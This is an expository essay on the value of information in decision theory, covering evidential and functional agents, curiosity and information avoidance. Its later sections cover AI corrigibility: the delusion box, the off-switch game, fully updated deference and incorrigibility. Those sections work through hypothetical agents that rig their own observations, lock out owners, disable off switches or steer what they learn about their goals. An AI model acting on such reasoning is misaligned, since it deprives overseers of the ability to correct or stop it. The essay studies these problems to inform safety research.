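An agent may also pay because of a true message that someone has sent for that purpose. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an AI system trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal and predicts how the system would respond to a request for $100 million. She sends the request only if exactly one of these is true:

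- There is no scandal, and the system will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the system will refuse.

The message explains this rule. Once it arrives, paying proves that there is no scandal, and refusing proves that there is one. An evidential agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. But paying doesn't make a scandal any less likely, as a comparison of the two policies shows when the researcher predicts perfectly.

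| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Message arrives, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | No message, loses nothing | Message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

If the system knew beforehand that it would pay, it should give up as much as $99.6 million to make itself visibly unreachable. The message would be true and good news, but the system would be better off without it.

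In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) retell the story with termites instead of a scandal and call it XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". They point out that the tickle defense fails here too, because an evidential agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly. Isaacs and Levinstein consider Torture the stronger case against evidential theory because it needs no exotic predictor and John interferes with the signal himself.

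### In defense of evidential agents

Isaacs and Levinstein report that Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory, distinguishes several senses in which an agent might behave like an ostrich. Some of these senses fit the agents of every standard decision theory, while others don't fit even evidential agents. Ahmed prefers to limit the criticism to theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic.

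Evidential theory doesn't recommend taking the pill. The agent rates each act using its current probabilities, conditional on that act, and taking the pill is no evidence that the world is going well. A forest agent that follows evidential theory would not take a pill to convince itself that all its trees were healthy. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but maintain that paying in Torture is a mistake, whatever we call it.

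Defenders of evidential theory can also cite its agents' results. Evidential agents usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars, as do those that pay to stay ignorant in Optional Newcomb. Ahmed and Huw Price have argued on this basis that causal theory recommends an option that everyone can see does worse on average. But the same argument counts against evidential theory in Torture, where those who pay lose money and are tortured as often as everyone else.

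Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives another case where evidential agents do worse. A player sees how a fair coin lands and then publicly plays Up or Down. An opponent who has accurately predicted the player's strategy but can't see the coin guesses how it landed. After heads, Up is clearly better for the player. After tails, an evidential agent plays Down, because it expects 44 from Down if the opponent has predicted Down, and 34 from Up if the opponent has predicted Up.

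The evidential agent's moves reveal to the opponent how the coin landed, so the agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, or 42 on average. An agent that follows one version of causal theory always plays Up. The opponent then has to guess at random, and this agent gets 127 on average, mainly because it wins 400 when the coin lands heads and the opponent guesses tails. An evidential agent would also play Up if it hadn't seen the coin and the opponent knew this, so it should pay up to 85 not to see the coin.

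Weatherson argues that causal and evidential decision theory each make their followers richer in some games, so evidentialists can't use their success in Newcomb's problem to show that they are right. He doesn't conclude that causal theory is better.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory as an alternative. It starts from the idea that an accurate predictor's forecast depends on the same decision procedure as the agent's act, so the agent asks which output of that procedure would lead to the best results. In updateless versions, the agent compares whole policies, which assign an act to every possible observation, using the probabilities it had before observing anything.

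Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she predicts that you will leave the $1,000 in the first when you see the second full. Evidential and causal agents would take both boxes if they saw them full, so they rarely find the million. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 when the second box is full expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, because it still takes the $1,000 when the second box is empty. If its policy were always to take both, it would expect $11,000. A functional agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million, so it doesn't need to avoid looking.

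Yudkowsky and Soares argue that functional agents never give information a negative value, because they always act as they would have committed to acting. Such agents do avoid the other payments we have considered. They refuse the researcher's demand and buy neither of the seller's boxes. In John's position they keep the dollar, because a policy of paying loses money and leaves the chance of torture at 50%.

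But the claim holds only if nobody penalizes the agent for looking. If a predictor fills a box only for agents she expects not to look, a functional agent has good reason not to look.

Ignoring what it has learned can also cost the agent a lot of money. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer's program will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly predicts this less than 0.1% of the time, a policy of refusing loses less than $1,000 on average, so a functional agent refuses. It still refuses when it has received the blackmail letter and knows that she has made a mistake, and it loses $1,000,000. Weatherson considers such known mistakes a reason to doubt theories of this kind.

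A functional agent must also know which facts depend on the output of its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working this out, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow offer a repair that doesn't require a new theory of choice. It is Conditionality, the advice we met earlier to make an act depend on the answer to a question. They arrived at it from two counterexamples to Good's theorem. One is the unmarked clock, and the other uses Allais's gambles, which violate the independence axiom. (That axiom is about preferences and is separate from the independence of acts and states.)

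Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the gambles pay these amounts in millions of dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As we saw, many people prefer A to B but D to C. Suppose such a person can first learn, for free, whether the number is above 11. If it is, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D, so the news doesn't help. If it isn't, A is the same gamble as C, and B is the same as D. The person must then rank the two pairs the same way, so in at least one pair they will be willing to take the gamble they now reject. They should refuse the news before choosing from that pair.

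They have no reason to refuse a free choice of *rules*, because "take D whatever the number is" is one of the rules. Ahmed and Salow prove Conditionality from little more than the assumption of transitive preferences. Good's theorem requires two further premises. The first is that every observation completely answers some question, which a glance at the clock does not do. The second is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same result as choosing a rule in advance, which is not true for people with Allais's preferences.

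It is also false of an evidential agent in Optional Newcomb. If a machine could take the boxes for the agent, and the predictor could foresee the machine's instructions, the agent would instruct it to take only the opaque box, whatever was inside. The agent could then look for free and still expect $990,000. If John could choose a rule before the first light, he would likewise want one against paying, because at that point a policy of paying is no evidence about the coin.

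A causal agent has to choose its rule before the prediction. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller fills the boxes on Sunday. If the buyer could bind itself to a rule on Monday, it would choose to buy a box, because no rule could then change the contents. It would instead choose to buy nothing if it could bind itself on Saturday in a way that the seller would take into account.

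## Agents that want the report rather than the fact

So far, the agent's utility has depended only on outcomes, such as trees and money, and not on its beliefs about them. But people often care about their beliefs too, as when they worry about a test result or look forward to a holiday. Economists model this with belief-based utility, in which beliefs enter the utility function directly. An agent with this kind of utility may buy news it can't use, or avoid news that would help it make a better decision.

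### Why enjoying good news is not enough

Suppose the forest agent's sprayer is broken again. The agent thinks blight is 30% likely and forecasts 82 surviving trees, and a perfect report would change the forecast to 100 or 40. This time, though, its utility depends only on the forecast it holds tonight, not on the trees.

If an agent's utility equals its forecast, enjoying good news gives it no reason to look, because the possible rises and falls in the forecast cancel out on average. *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge* (Golman and Loewenstein, 2014) credits this point to Eliaz and Spiegler. The agent has a reason to look, or to avoid looking, only if its utility is a curved function of the forecast.

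| Utility of forecasting m trees | Without report | With report | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| m (straight line) | 82 | 82 | Nothing |
| m²/100 (curves upward) | 67.2 | 74.8 | 4.7 trees to see the report |
| 10√m (curves downward) | 90.6 | 89.0 | 2.8 trees to avoid it |

The utility of the agent in the last row is the square root of the forecast, and the report makes the forecast riskier. The earlier square-root agent's utility depended on the actual number of trees instead, so a report it couldn't use left its expected utility unchanged.

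An agent can also avoid news that would help it. Suppose the sprayer works, and the agent values trees but also feels dread. When it thinks the probability of blight is p, the dread is as bad as losing 40p² trees. A perfect report is worth seven trees because it improves the decision about whether to spray. But it also increases the expected dread. Without the report, the agent thinks the probability of blight is 30%, so its dread is as bad as losing 3.6 trees. With the report, it has a 30% chance of dread as bad as losing 40 trees, or 12 on average. The increase of 8.4 is more than the report is worth, so the agent would give up as many as 1.4 trees to avoid the report. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that getting the report doesn't affect the outcomes, because dread is one of the outcomes for this agent.

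### Paying for useless news

Bennett, Bode and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested whether people would pay for news they couldn't use. In each round, participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents and waited 18 seconds for the result. During the wait, five cards turned over one by one. Participants could choose a set of cards in which a black majority meant a win and a red majority a loss, or a set whose colors meant nothing. They knew their choice couldn't affect the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted only if they won. At the highest price, choosing it cut their expected winnings by a quarter.

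The 40 participants in the first experiment chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. They chose these cards less often as the price rose, but some still bought them at 5 cents. A second group of 40 gave up 2.8%, and chose the informative cards slightly more often when the cards turned over faster.

Some of these purchases could be careless key presses. But Bennett and colleagues compared a model in which people want only money and sometimes err with one that adds a penalty for time spent in uncertainty, and the second fitted 37 of the first 40 participants better. If people had bought the cards just to learn how the game worked, their choices might also have changed over the seven blocks of the experiment, but there was no significant change.

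People also misjudge the value of news they can use. Je and Jeong (2025), in *Does the Size of the Signal Space Matter?*, asked 179 people to guess the color of a ball drawn from a box that a computer had picked. A correct guess earned 100 points. Learning which box it was raised the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 70%, so it was worth 20 points to anyone who wanted the most points on average. The average offer for this information was 23.6 points with two boxes and 29.8 with five, although it was equally useful in both cases.

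Je and Jeong suggest that people pay to reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. For example, someone might guess the color of a ball drawn from a box picked at random, where each box holds ten red and blue balls. In one case there are two boxes, with seven and three red balls, and in another there are three, with eight, five and two. Knowing the box raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 70% in both cases, but it reduces entropy by an average of 0.12 bits in the first and 0.19 in the second.

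Curiosity may not explain all of the overpayment. In a follow-up with 130 people, they offered an average of 24.8 points for information worth 10 and 38.0 for information worth 50. Their offers rose with the information's usefulness, but much too little, and some of them may just have been bad at working out prices. In another follow-up, the information was free and 158 people bid for the whole lottery. The number of boxes made no clear difference to their bids, so Je and Jeong had to add an assumption about what people compare their situation to.

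### Curiosity and its rivals

Golman and Loewenstein explain curiosity through information gaps, which are questions a person is aware of but can't answer. In their theory, utility depends on beliefs and on how much attention each belief gets. A question gets more attention if more depends on the answer, if something in the situation brings it to mind, or if the answer comes as a surprise.

In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues use this theory to divide the desire for an answer into three parts that add up to the total:

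- Instrumental value is the gain from better decisions, as in earlier sections.
- Curiosity is the gain from changing beliefs while attention stays the same. In their model, it equals the expected reduction in entropy, multiplied by the attention the question already has.
- Motivated attention is the gain or loss from thinking more about the answer once it is known.

We can apply this to the agent with the broken sprayer, for which the instrumental value is zero. We assume that, per unit of attention, being sure the forest is healthy is worth 1, being sure it is blighted is worth −3, and each bit of uncertainty subtracts 1. For simplicity, we also assume that any news raises attention from one unit to two.

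| Probability of blight | Curiosity | Motivated attention | Desire for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.20 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.97 | −1.40 | −0.43 |

This agent wants the report when it expects good news and avoids it when it expects bad news. An agent with a downward-curving utility can't behave like this, because it avoids the report whenever it is uncertain. Golman and colleagues raise this objection to many earlier models of avoidance.

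They tested their own theory in five online experiments with 2,361 people. In one, participants who had just failed to solve a puzzle could click repeatedly to see the answer, which no longer affected their pay. They were more persistent if this puzzle was usually the only one that had kept them from earning a $2 bonus. In another, people were keener to see their test scores after an easy test than after a hard one. These results support the theory, though the experiments changed attention only indirectly, and someone who has just missed a bonus may have other reasons to want the answer.

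In another theory, by the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus, people can prefer uncertainty to end early. This can explain why Bennett's participants paid, but Golman and colleagues object that such theories can't distinguish questions with the same probabilities. The theories would predict equal interest in two football games with the same odds, even if you had watched one from the start and only just switched on the other. Some economists instead think people buy useless news to feel more confident about a decision they have made. Bennett and colleagues reply that their lottery involved no earlier decision.

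It is also unclear whether people like finding out or dislike not knowing. As Bennett and colleagues note, their penalty for uncertainty can be rewritten as a bonus for information without changing any prediction, so we can't tell which is right from choices alone. Boredom could also contribute, if people stop paying attention to meaningless cards. The experimenters tried to prevent this by making participants respond quickly whenever a white X appeared, but they couldn't rule out boredom.

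Curiosity may still be useful. Bennett and colleagues suggest that it encourages exploration in environments where nobody could calculate what a piece of information is worth. A fixed taste for information would then roughly substitute for the calculations we have been doing, though it would sometimes lead people to buy a useless report.

### Looking away

In *Attention Utility* (2025), Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues studied when British investors logged in to their brokerage accounts. From about 97,000 accounts, they selected five-day periods after someone had bought a stock and made no further trades. If the new stock had risen since the previous day, the investor was 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in, a relative increase of 8.2%. The effort of checking, which we considered earlier, can't by itself explain this, because logging in is no harder after a loss.

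The investors seem to have avoided looking at losses they already knew about, since their logins could hardly have followed the price if they hadn't known it. Investors with gains were also more likely to log in repeatedly at weekends, when the market was closed and there was nothing new to learn.

In one experiment, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues emailed investors the recent performance of one of their stocks, then offered to pay them for answering questions about it. Investors whose stock had gained were 20.8% more likely to take part. In a second experiment, doubling the payment affected participation less than whether the stock had gained or lost. In a third, promising new information about the stock had little effect. These results are evidence for motivated attention, because an investor whose utility depended only on beliefs would have no reason to avoid a fact they already believed.

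Some people refuse medical news about themselves. In *Research Participant Interest in Learning Results of Biomarker Tests for Alzheimer Disease*, Goswami, Hartz and colleagues (2025) offered test results to 274 people aged 65 or over who had no cognitive impairment, and 110 (40%) declined. This figure includes people who never answered a letter and two phone messages, so some may not have chosen deliberately. But of 26 who gave interviews, 21 described the knowledge as a burden. People with an affected parent declined more often than others (47% compared with 33%), which fits the idea that we avoid news we expect to be bad. Seven of those interviewed said they might change their minds if a preventive treatment became available, which would give the results more instrumental value.

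Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, combined data on 564,497 people and estimated that 30% avoided medical information or were likely to. The estimates ranged from 24% for diabetes to 41% for Alzheimer's disease. The Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies and has a confidence interval from 2% to 81%, so these estimates don't show that people avoid news more when they can do less about it.

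### Informative news or agreeable news

People may also prefer a source because it tells them what they already believe. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) tested this in experiments with over 7,000 US voters. Participants were told about official reports that each contained one figure awkward for Democrats and one awkward for Republicans. Some then learned that the Boston Herald had published both figures, and others that it had published only one. Everyone could then sign up for a newsletter of the newspaper's articles.

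When the paper had left out the figure that helped Democrats, sign-ups among Biden voters fell 8.6 percentage points from 18.1%. Trump voters' sign-ups hardly changed, although they too considered the newsletter less accurate. When the paper had left out the figure that helped Republicans, sign-ups fell 5.2 points from 19.1% among Trump voters and a statistically insignificant 2.6 points among Biden voters.

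If people wanted only accuracy, either kind of bias should have put them off. Friendly bias should have attracted them if they wanted only agreement, but it didn't significantly increase sign-ups in either group. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the two motives are about equally important.

This paper replaced an earlier one, which had a more surprising result. In *Do People Value More Informative News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2019) found that demand for a New York Times article fell by 3.5 points, or 13%, when people learned that the newspaper had reported both figures in an earlier story. A wish for agreeable news explained only some of the differences between political groups.

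Someone who prefers a source with a friendly bias may want useful information rather than comfort, since the most useful source can be one biased towards what the agent already plans to do, as we saw with the alarmist and the denier. Few of the voters gave reasons of this kind when Chopra and colleagues asked them to explain the paper's choice of figures or their own decision to subscribe, but people can report only the motives they are aware of.

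### The delusion box

A machine can more literally want the report instead of the fact, because its designers may define its utility by the signals it receives. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask what such a machine would do if it could control those signals. Their agents are idealized learners with unlimited computing power. The agents consider every program that could be generating their observations and choose the actions with the highest expected utility. Each agent also has a "delusion box", which can change an observation before the agent receives it. The agent writes the box's program as part of its action.

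Ring and Orseau consider four types of agent:

- A reinforcement-learning agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 every time. If it would get an average reward of r without using the box, it starts using it, at the latest, once it thinks the probability that there is a box is above 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, this is about 67%.
- A goal-seeking agent gets one unit of utility when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of this. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly, but the box can produce convincing observations in three. Using the box is then better if the agent thinks there is more than one chance in 2⁷, or 128, that the box exists.
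- A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce a simple sequence and shuts out the unpredictable world.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It already knows what it told the box to show, so fake observations soon have nothing more to teach it.

The paper presents these results as "statements" supported by arguments, not as theorems. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is the most limited, because it concerns a version that already knows the true environment and shows only that this version won't use the box *consistently*. Ring and Orseau expect similar behavior from a version that still has to learn about its environment. But even a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't care about trees, and would lose interest in a forest once it could predict what the forest would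 do.

They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, and introduce a survival agent, which gets utility as long as its original program is intact. They argue that, in a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent and the survival agent have the same best strategy. The box can give the reinforcement-learning agent the maximum reward forever, so the only remaining risk is a change to its program. Such an agent would give something up to learn about threats to itself, but not to learn about the task its designers wanted it to do.

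The survival agent may also avoid finding things out. If it suspects that an action would erase its program for one step, it may never try that action again, and so never learn whether the danger has passed.

### Goals about the world, seen through a screen

None of the first four agents has a goal about the world. Even the goal-seeking agent judges success only by its observations. The survival agent comes closest, because its utility depends on its actual program. Ring and Orseau find it intuitively clear that this agent would avoid the box unless the environment punished it for doing so. But in their model the agent also observes its program through a channel that the box can't alter, so it isn't tempted to fake this observation.

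The forest example shows what would change if the agent had a goal about the world. Suppose the sprayer works, and a screen shows the agent a perfect report on blight now and later, at the end of the year, the number of surviving trees. The agent can rig the screen to show 100 trees at the end, but it would then lose the blight report.

| | Expected surviving trees | Expected number on the screen |
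|---|---|---|
| Leave the screen alone | 94 | 94 |
| Rig the screen | 87 | 100 |

An agent that wants trees leaves the screen alone, and would give up as many as seven trees to stop someone else from rigging it. An agent that wants a high number on the screen would give up the whole forest to rig it, because the screen would still show 100. Unlike the evidential agents that gave something up to spoil a warning light, it doesn't need to treat its own acts as evidence to do this.

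If nobody can rig the screen, the two agents behave identically. Both spray when it reports blight, and both would give up seven trees for the screen's report, so we can't tell from how much they would give up for news which of them cares about the forest.

The distinction is also harder to state than it looks, because the agent that wants trees knows about them only through the screen. It has to forecast the number of trees from its past observations and actions, and we could describe it as maximizing that forecast, which makes its goal seem to concern observations too. The difference is that its forecast takes into account how each observation came about. If this agent rigs the screen to show 100, it knows the number is fake and still forecasts 87 trees. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent ignores its own actions when it judges success, so it values a fake 100 as much as a real one.

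The same reasoning applies to the agents with belief-based utility, as long as they update correctly, because a number they faked themselves doesn't make them more hopeful. The agent whose utility curves downward might still rig the screen to avoid seeing the real report, while the one whose utility curves upward would want to keep the screen accurate.

An agent that wants trees is safe from deluding itself only if it understands how its screen works. Suppose one control rigs the screen to show 100, but the agent believes that this control releases fertilizer. It will see the number rise to 100 whenever it uses the control, take this as confirmation, and keep using it while the forest dies.

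## What an AI certain of its objective would learn from people

The agent that mistakes its screen control for fertilizer would lose fewer trees if someone told it what the control does. It wants trees, so it would pay for this news. But suppose the forest's owner told it that it should never have been counting trees, because she wanted a meadow. An agent certain of its objective can't use this as guidance, because it compares acts only by how many trees they would leave, and her wishes don't change that number.

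People can tell an agent how well it is meeting its goal, or what its goal should be. If the objective is fixed and certain, the usual formula can give the first kind of news a positive value, but it gives the second kind zero, unless people's wishes also affect what will happen to the trees.

An agent with a fixed objective will often give something up to learn what people want. Suppose an agent's objective is to maximize the number of trees in a forest, and it will end up with 87 if its owner doesn't interfere. There is a 20% chance that she wants a meadow and will reprogram the agent to clear the forest, leaving no trees. The agent can lock her out, but this takes time away from the forest and loses ten trees. If it doesn't know what she wants, it locks her out, because it then expects 77 trees instead of 0.8 × 87 = 69.6. If it could find out first, it would lock her out only when necessary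 and expect 0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 77 = 85. It would therefore give up as many as eight trees to find out. It might also give up some trees to learn whether she likes trees and would help with spraying.

A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, makes the same point about AI systems with the wrong goals, which would still try, for instrumental reasons, to learn what people want. An AI may therefore ask many questions about our wishes without intending to fulfill them.

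### The off-switch game

One proposed remedy is to make the AI uncertain of its objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an act worth U to the person, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is U.
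- It can switch itself off, for a result of 0.
- It can propose the act and wait. The person then either allows the act, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

A person who knows U and chooses rationally allows the act only if U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, written E[max(U, 0)]. Without the person, the robot gets the better of E[U] and 0. The value of deferring is therefore

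E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the value of perfect information about whether U is positive. Like the value of information in Good's theorem, it is never negative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the analogy. They prove that the value is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops the act whenever it would do harm. The robot would give up to 4 to keep its off switch working.

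The person's decision has to depend on what the act is worth. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would rather act.

A robot that is certain of its objective also gains nothing by deferring to a person. If it is sure the act is worth 10, it expects 10 whether it acts or defers to a perfect judge. If it thinks the judge has even a 1% chance of wrongly stopping it, deferring loses 0.1 on average, so it would disable the switch if doing so had no downside. In general, a robot that is certain of U has a reason to avoid deferring if there is any chance that the person will make a mistake.

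### How good the judge must be

If the judge stops a good act with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. Acting at once is worth 2, so a judge who errs at least 40% of the time is not worth consulting.

| Probability that the act is good | Best result without a judge | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs 20% of the time |
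|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that would otherwise act gains by deferring to a judge only if it is more likely than the judge to be wrong. A robot with a 5% chance of being wrong will therefore overrule a judge with a 20% chance, and by its own estimates it is right to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

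People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong decision shrinks as |U| grows. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² × (how strongly the person's decision responds to U, on average) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

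The first term is the benefit of being overruled for a reason, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person benefits most when the robot is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants, not when it is as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also concludes that a robot that is too uncertain will defer but be too inefficient to be useful.

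Deferring also differs from taking advice. A judge who is always wrong can still give useful advice, because a robot that hears the verdict and makes the decision itself can do the opposite and get 6. Deferring to that judge is worth 6 − 10 = −4. By its own estimates, then, the robot does at least as well by hearing the person's opinion and keeping control as by handing control over.

### Learning everything and then refusing to stop

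This is the starting point of an objection called fully updated deference. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on AI alignment, argues that if people know something about the AI's objective that the AI doesn't, its best option is to learn it from them and then carry on without them.

In the off-switch game with a perfect judge, the robot gains nothing by keeping control, because switching off is the best it can do when the act is bad. Suppose instead that when the act is bad, and the robot knows what the person wants, it could do something else worth 8. If it let itself be switched off, the person would carry on alone and achieve something worth 3.

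- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2.
- Learning what the person wants and keeping control is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2.

The robot would now give up as much as 2 to disable its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their model, the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's use of the switch, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

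The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It has a reason to consult people until they tell it the color is red, after which it has no further use for them. Even before then, it may resist being switched off if it expects to learn the answer later.

We could try to limit what the AI learns from people. *Problem of fully updated deference* considers making it believe that people's behavior reveals nothing about its objective, but then an attempt to switch it off would reveal nothing either. If what people do is good under every objective the AI still considers possible, the AI can probably find something even better under all of them. If no observation could resolve its uncertainty, it will maximize the average of the possible objectives, as if that were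 a fixed objective.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a person's action is among the best under two different goals, an assistant that sees it may remain uncertain which goal is the true one, however rational it takes the person to be. Suppose an assistant thinks two goals equally likely, then sees an action that is the only best one under the true goal but is tied for best with one other action under the other goal. Its probability for the true goal rises only to 2/3. The assistant therefore has a reason to ask further questions, but it needn't hand over control to get the answers.

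One reply to the objection is that refusing to stop is harmful only if the AI has learned the wrong objective. If the figures of 8 and 3 are correct, the person is better off when the robot keeps control. Yudkowsky, who defends the objection, accepts that a perfect rule for learning people's values would produce an AI that nobody needed to stop. But the off switch is there in case the rule is wrong, and an AI with a slightly wrong rule would resist just as firmly.

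*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell replies that finding a rule for learning values is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is more useful than a guess at the root of one enormous number. Yudkowsky agrees that such a rule is probably much simpler than a full description of human values, but says that this doesn't make the AI easier to switch off. Russell also maintains that the AI would let people switch it off, because it starts with weak assumptions about what they want and becomes more confident only gradually.

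Both can be right about different stages. If learning in some other way would lower the robot's payoff by more than 2, it does better to defer. Uncertainty can therefore keep an AI cooperative while it has much to learn and asking people is the easiest way to learn it. But the objection shows that we can't rely on this indefinitely, particularly if the AI learns faster than we can check what it has learned.

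### When the AI's model of people is wrong

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes from Soares and colleagues. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a single programming error can make an uncertain AI incorrigible.

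In Carey's example, an AI can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1. The risky route is therefore worth either 2 or −50. People know the value of θ, while the AI thinks the two values are equally likely. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI believes that the risky route is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

The faulty AI is still uncertain about θ, and an instruction from people would still give it information. But it thinks the risky route is better whatever θ is, so the instruction can't change its choice and has no value to it. An off switch doesn't help, because the AI values being off at 0. In the 5% of cases where the AI is faulty and θ is 1, it causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no other case yields more than 2, people would do better never to use the AI.

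The results improve if the programmers force the AI to obey a shutdown order. People can then tell it to take the safe route, and switch it off if it doesn't. The result is then 1 with a working AI and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty AI can bypass the point where the switch works, it will, and the average is negative again.

Another possible safeguard is for the AI to follow orders for a while and check whether it can predict them. If it can't, its model of people is wrong, and it defers from then on. Carey replies that this check needs a sound model too. Suppose the AI treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It will predict people's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then perform the bad action every time.

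Defenders of uncertain objectives can answer that no safety measure works if every part of the system is broken. Carey accepts this but wants shutdown to depend on as little as possible. He suggests a small module whose code people can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove the module even if its beliefs or objective are wrong. He thinks someone could describe such a system in which the AI also learns people's values.

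### Agents that can steer what they learn

An agent that learns its objective may be able to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of an agent that doesn't know whether it should value cakes or deaths. It thinks the two are equally likely, can either make one cake or cause three deaths, and may first ask its programmers which is right.

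If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and expects a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it expects to make one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability. It should judge each result by the values it will then have, which makes asking worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But a badly designed agent judges both results by its *present* values, which count a cake or a death as half a unit each. Asking is then worth only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, so this agent doesn't ask.

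Correcting this mistake isn't enough. Suppose the agent knows that the answer will be "cake", but its design keeps its values evenly split until it hears the answer. Asking is now worth 1, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so it avoids the question. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would be eager to ask. Armstrong therefore proposes a rule called conservation of expected ethics, which requires that, whatever the agent does, the expected probability that a value is correct equals its present probability. The forest agent's beliefs about blight already obey a rule like this.

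Even this rule leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before it acts. It expects to make 1.5 of the right thing. Someone then offers to tell it whether the right thing is the easy one or the hard one, and it knows that the answer will be "the hard one". Hearing this would lower its expectation to 1, so the agent avoids the news, even though the news satisfies the rule because it doesn't favor cakes or deaths overall. Armstrong closes the loophole by requiring the rule to hold conditional on every fact, but he admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

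In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues trained simulated agents that could behave in these ways. Each agent could ask its mother or its father whether it should become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer settled its objective. A banker got a reward of 10 for reaching some money, a doctor got 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and both lost 0.1 for every step. Until an agent asked, it weighted the two objectives equally.

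One agent knew that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It still went to its mother before going to the money, and earned 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 by a banker's standard, so the agent gave up 0.4 to hear an answer it already knew. Another agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but it asked neither and took the money, which it valued at 4.9. By a doctor's standard it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope.

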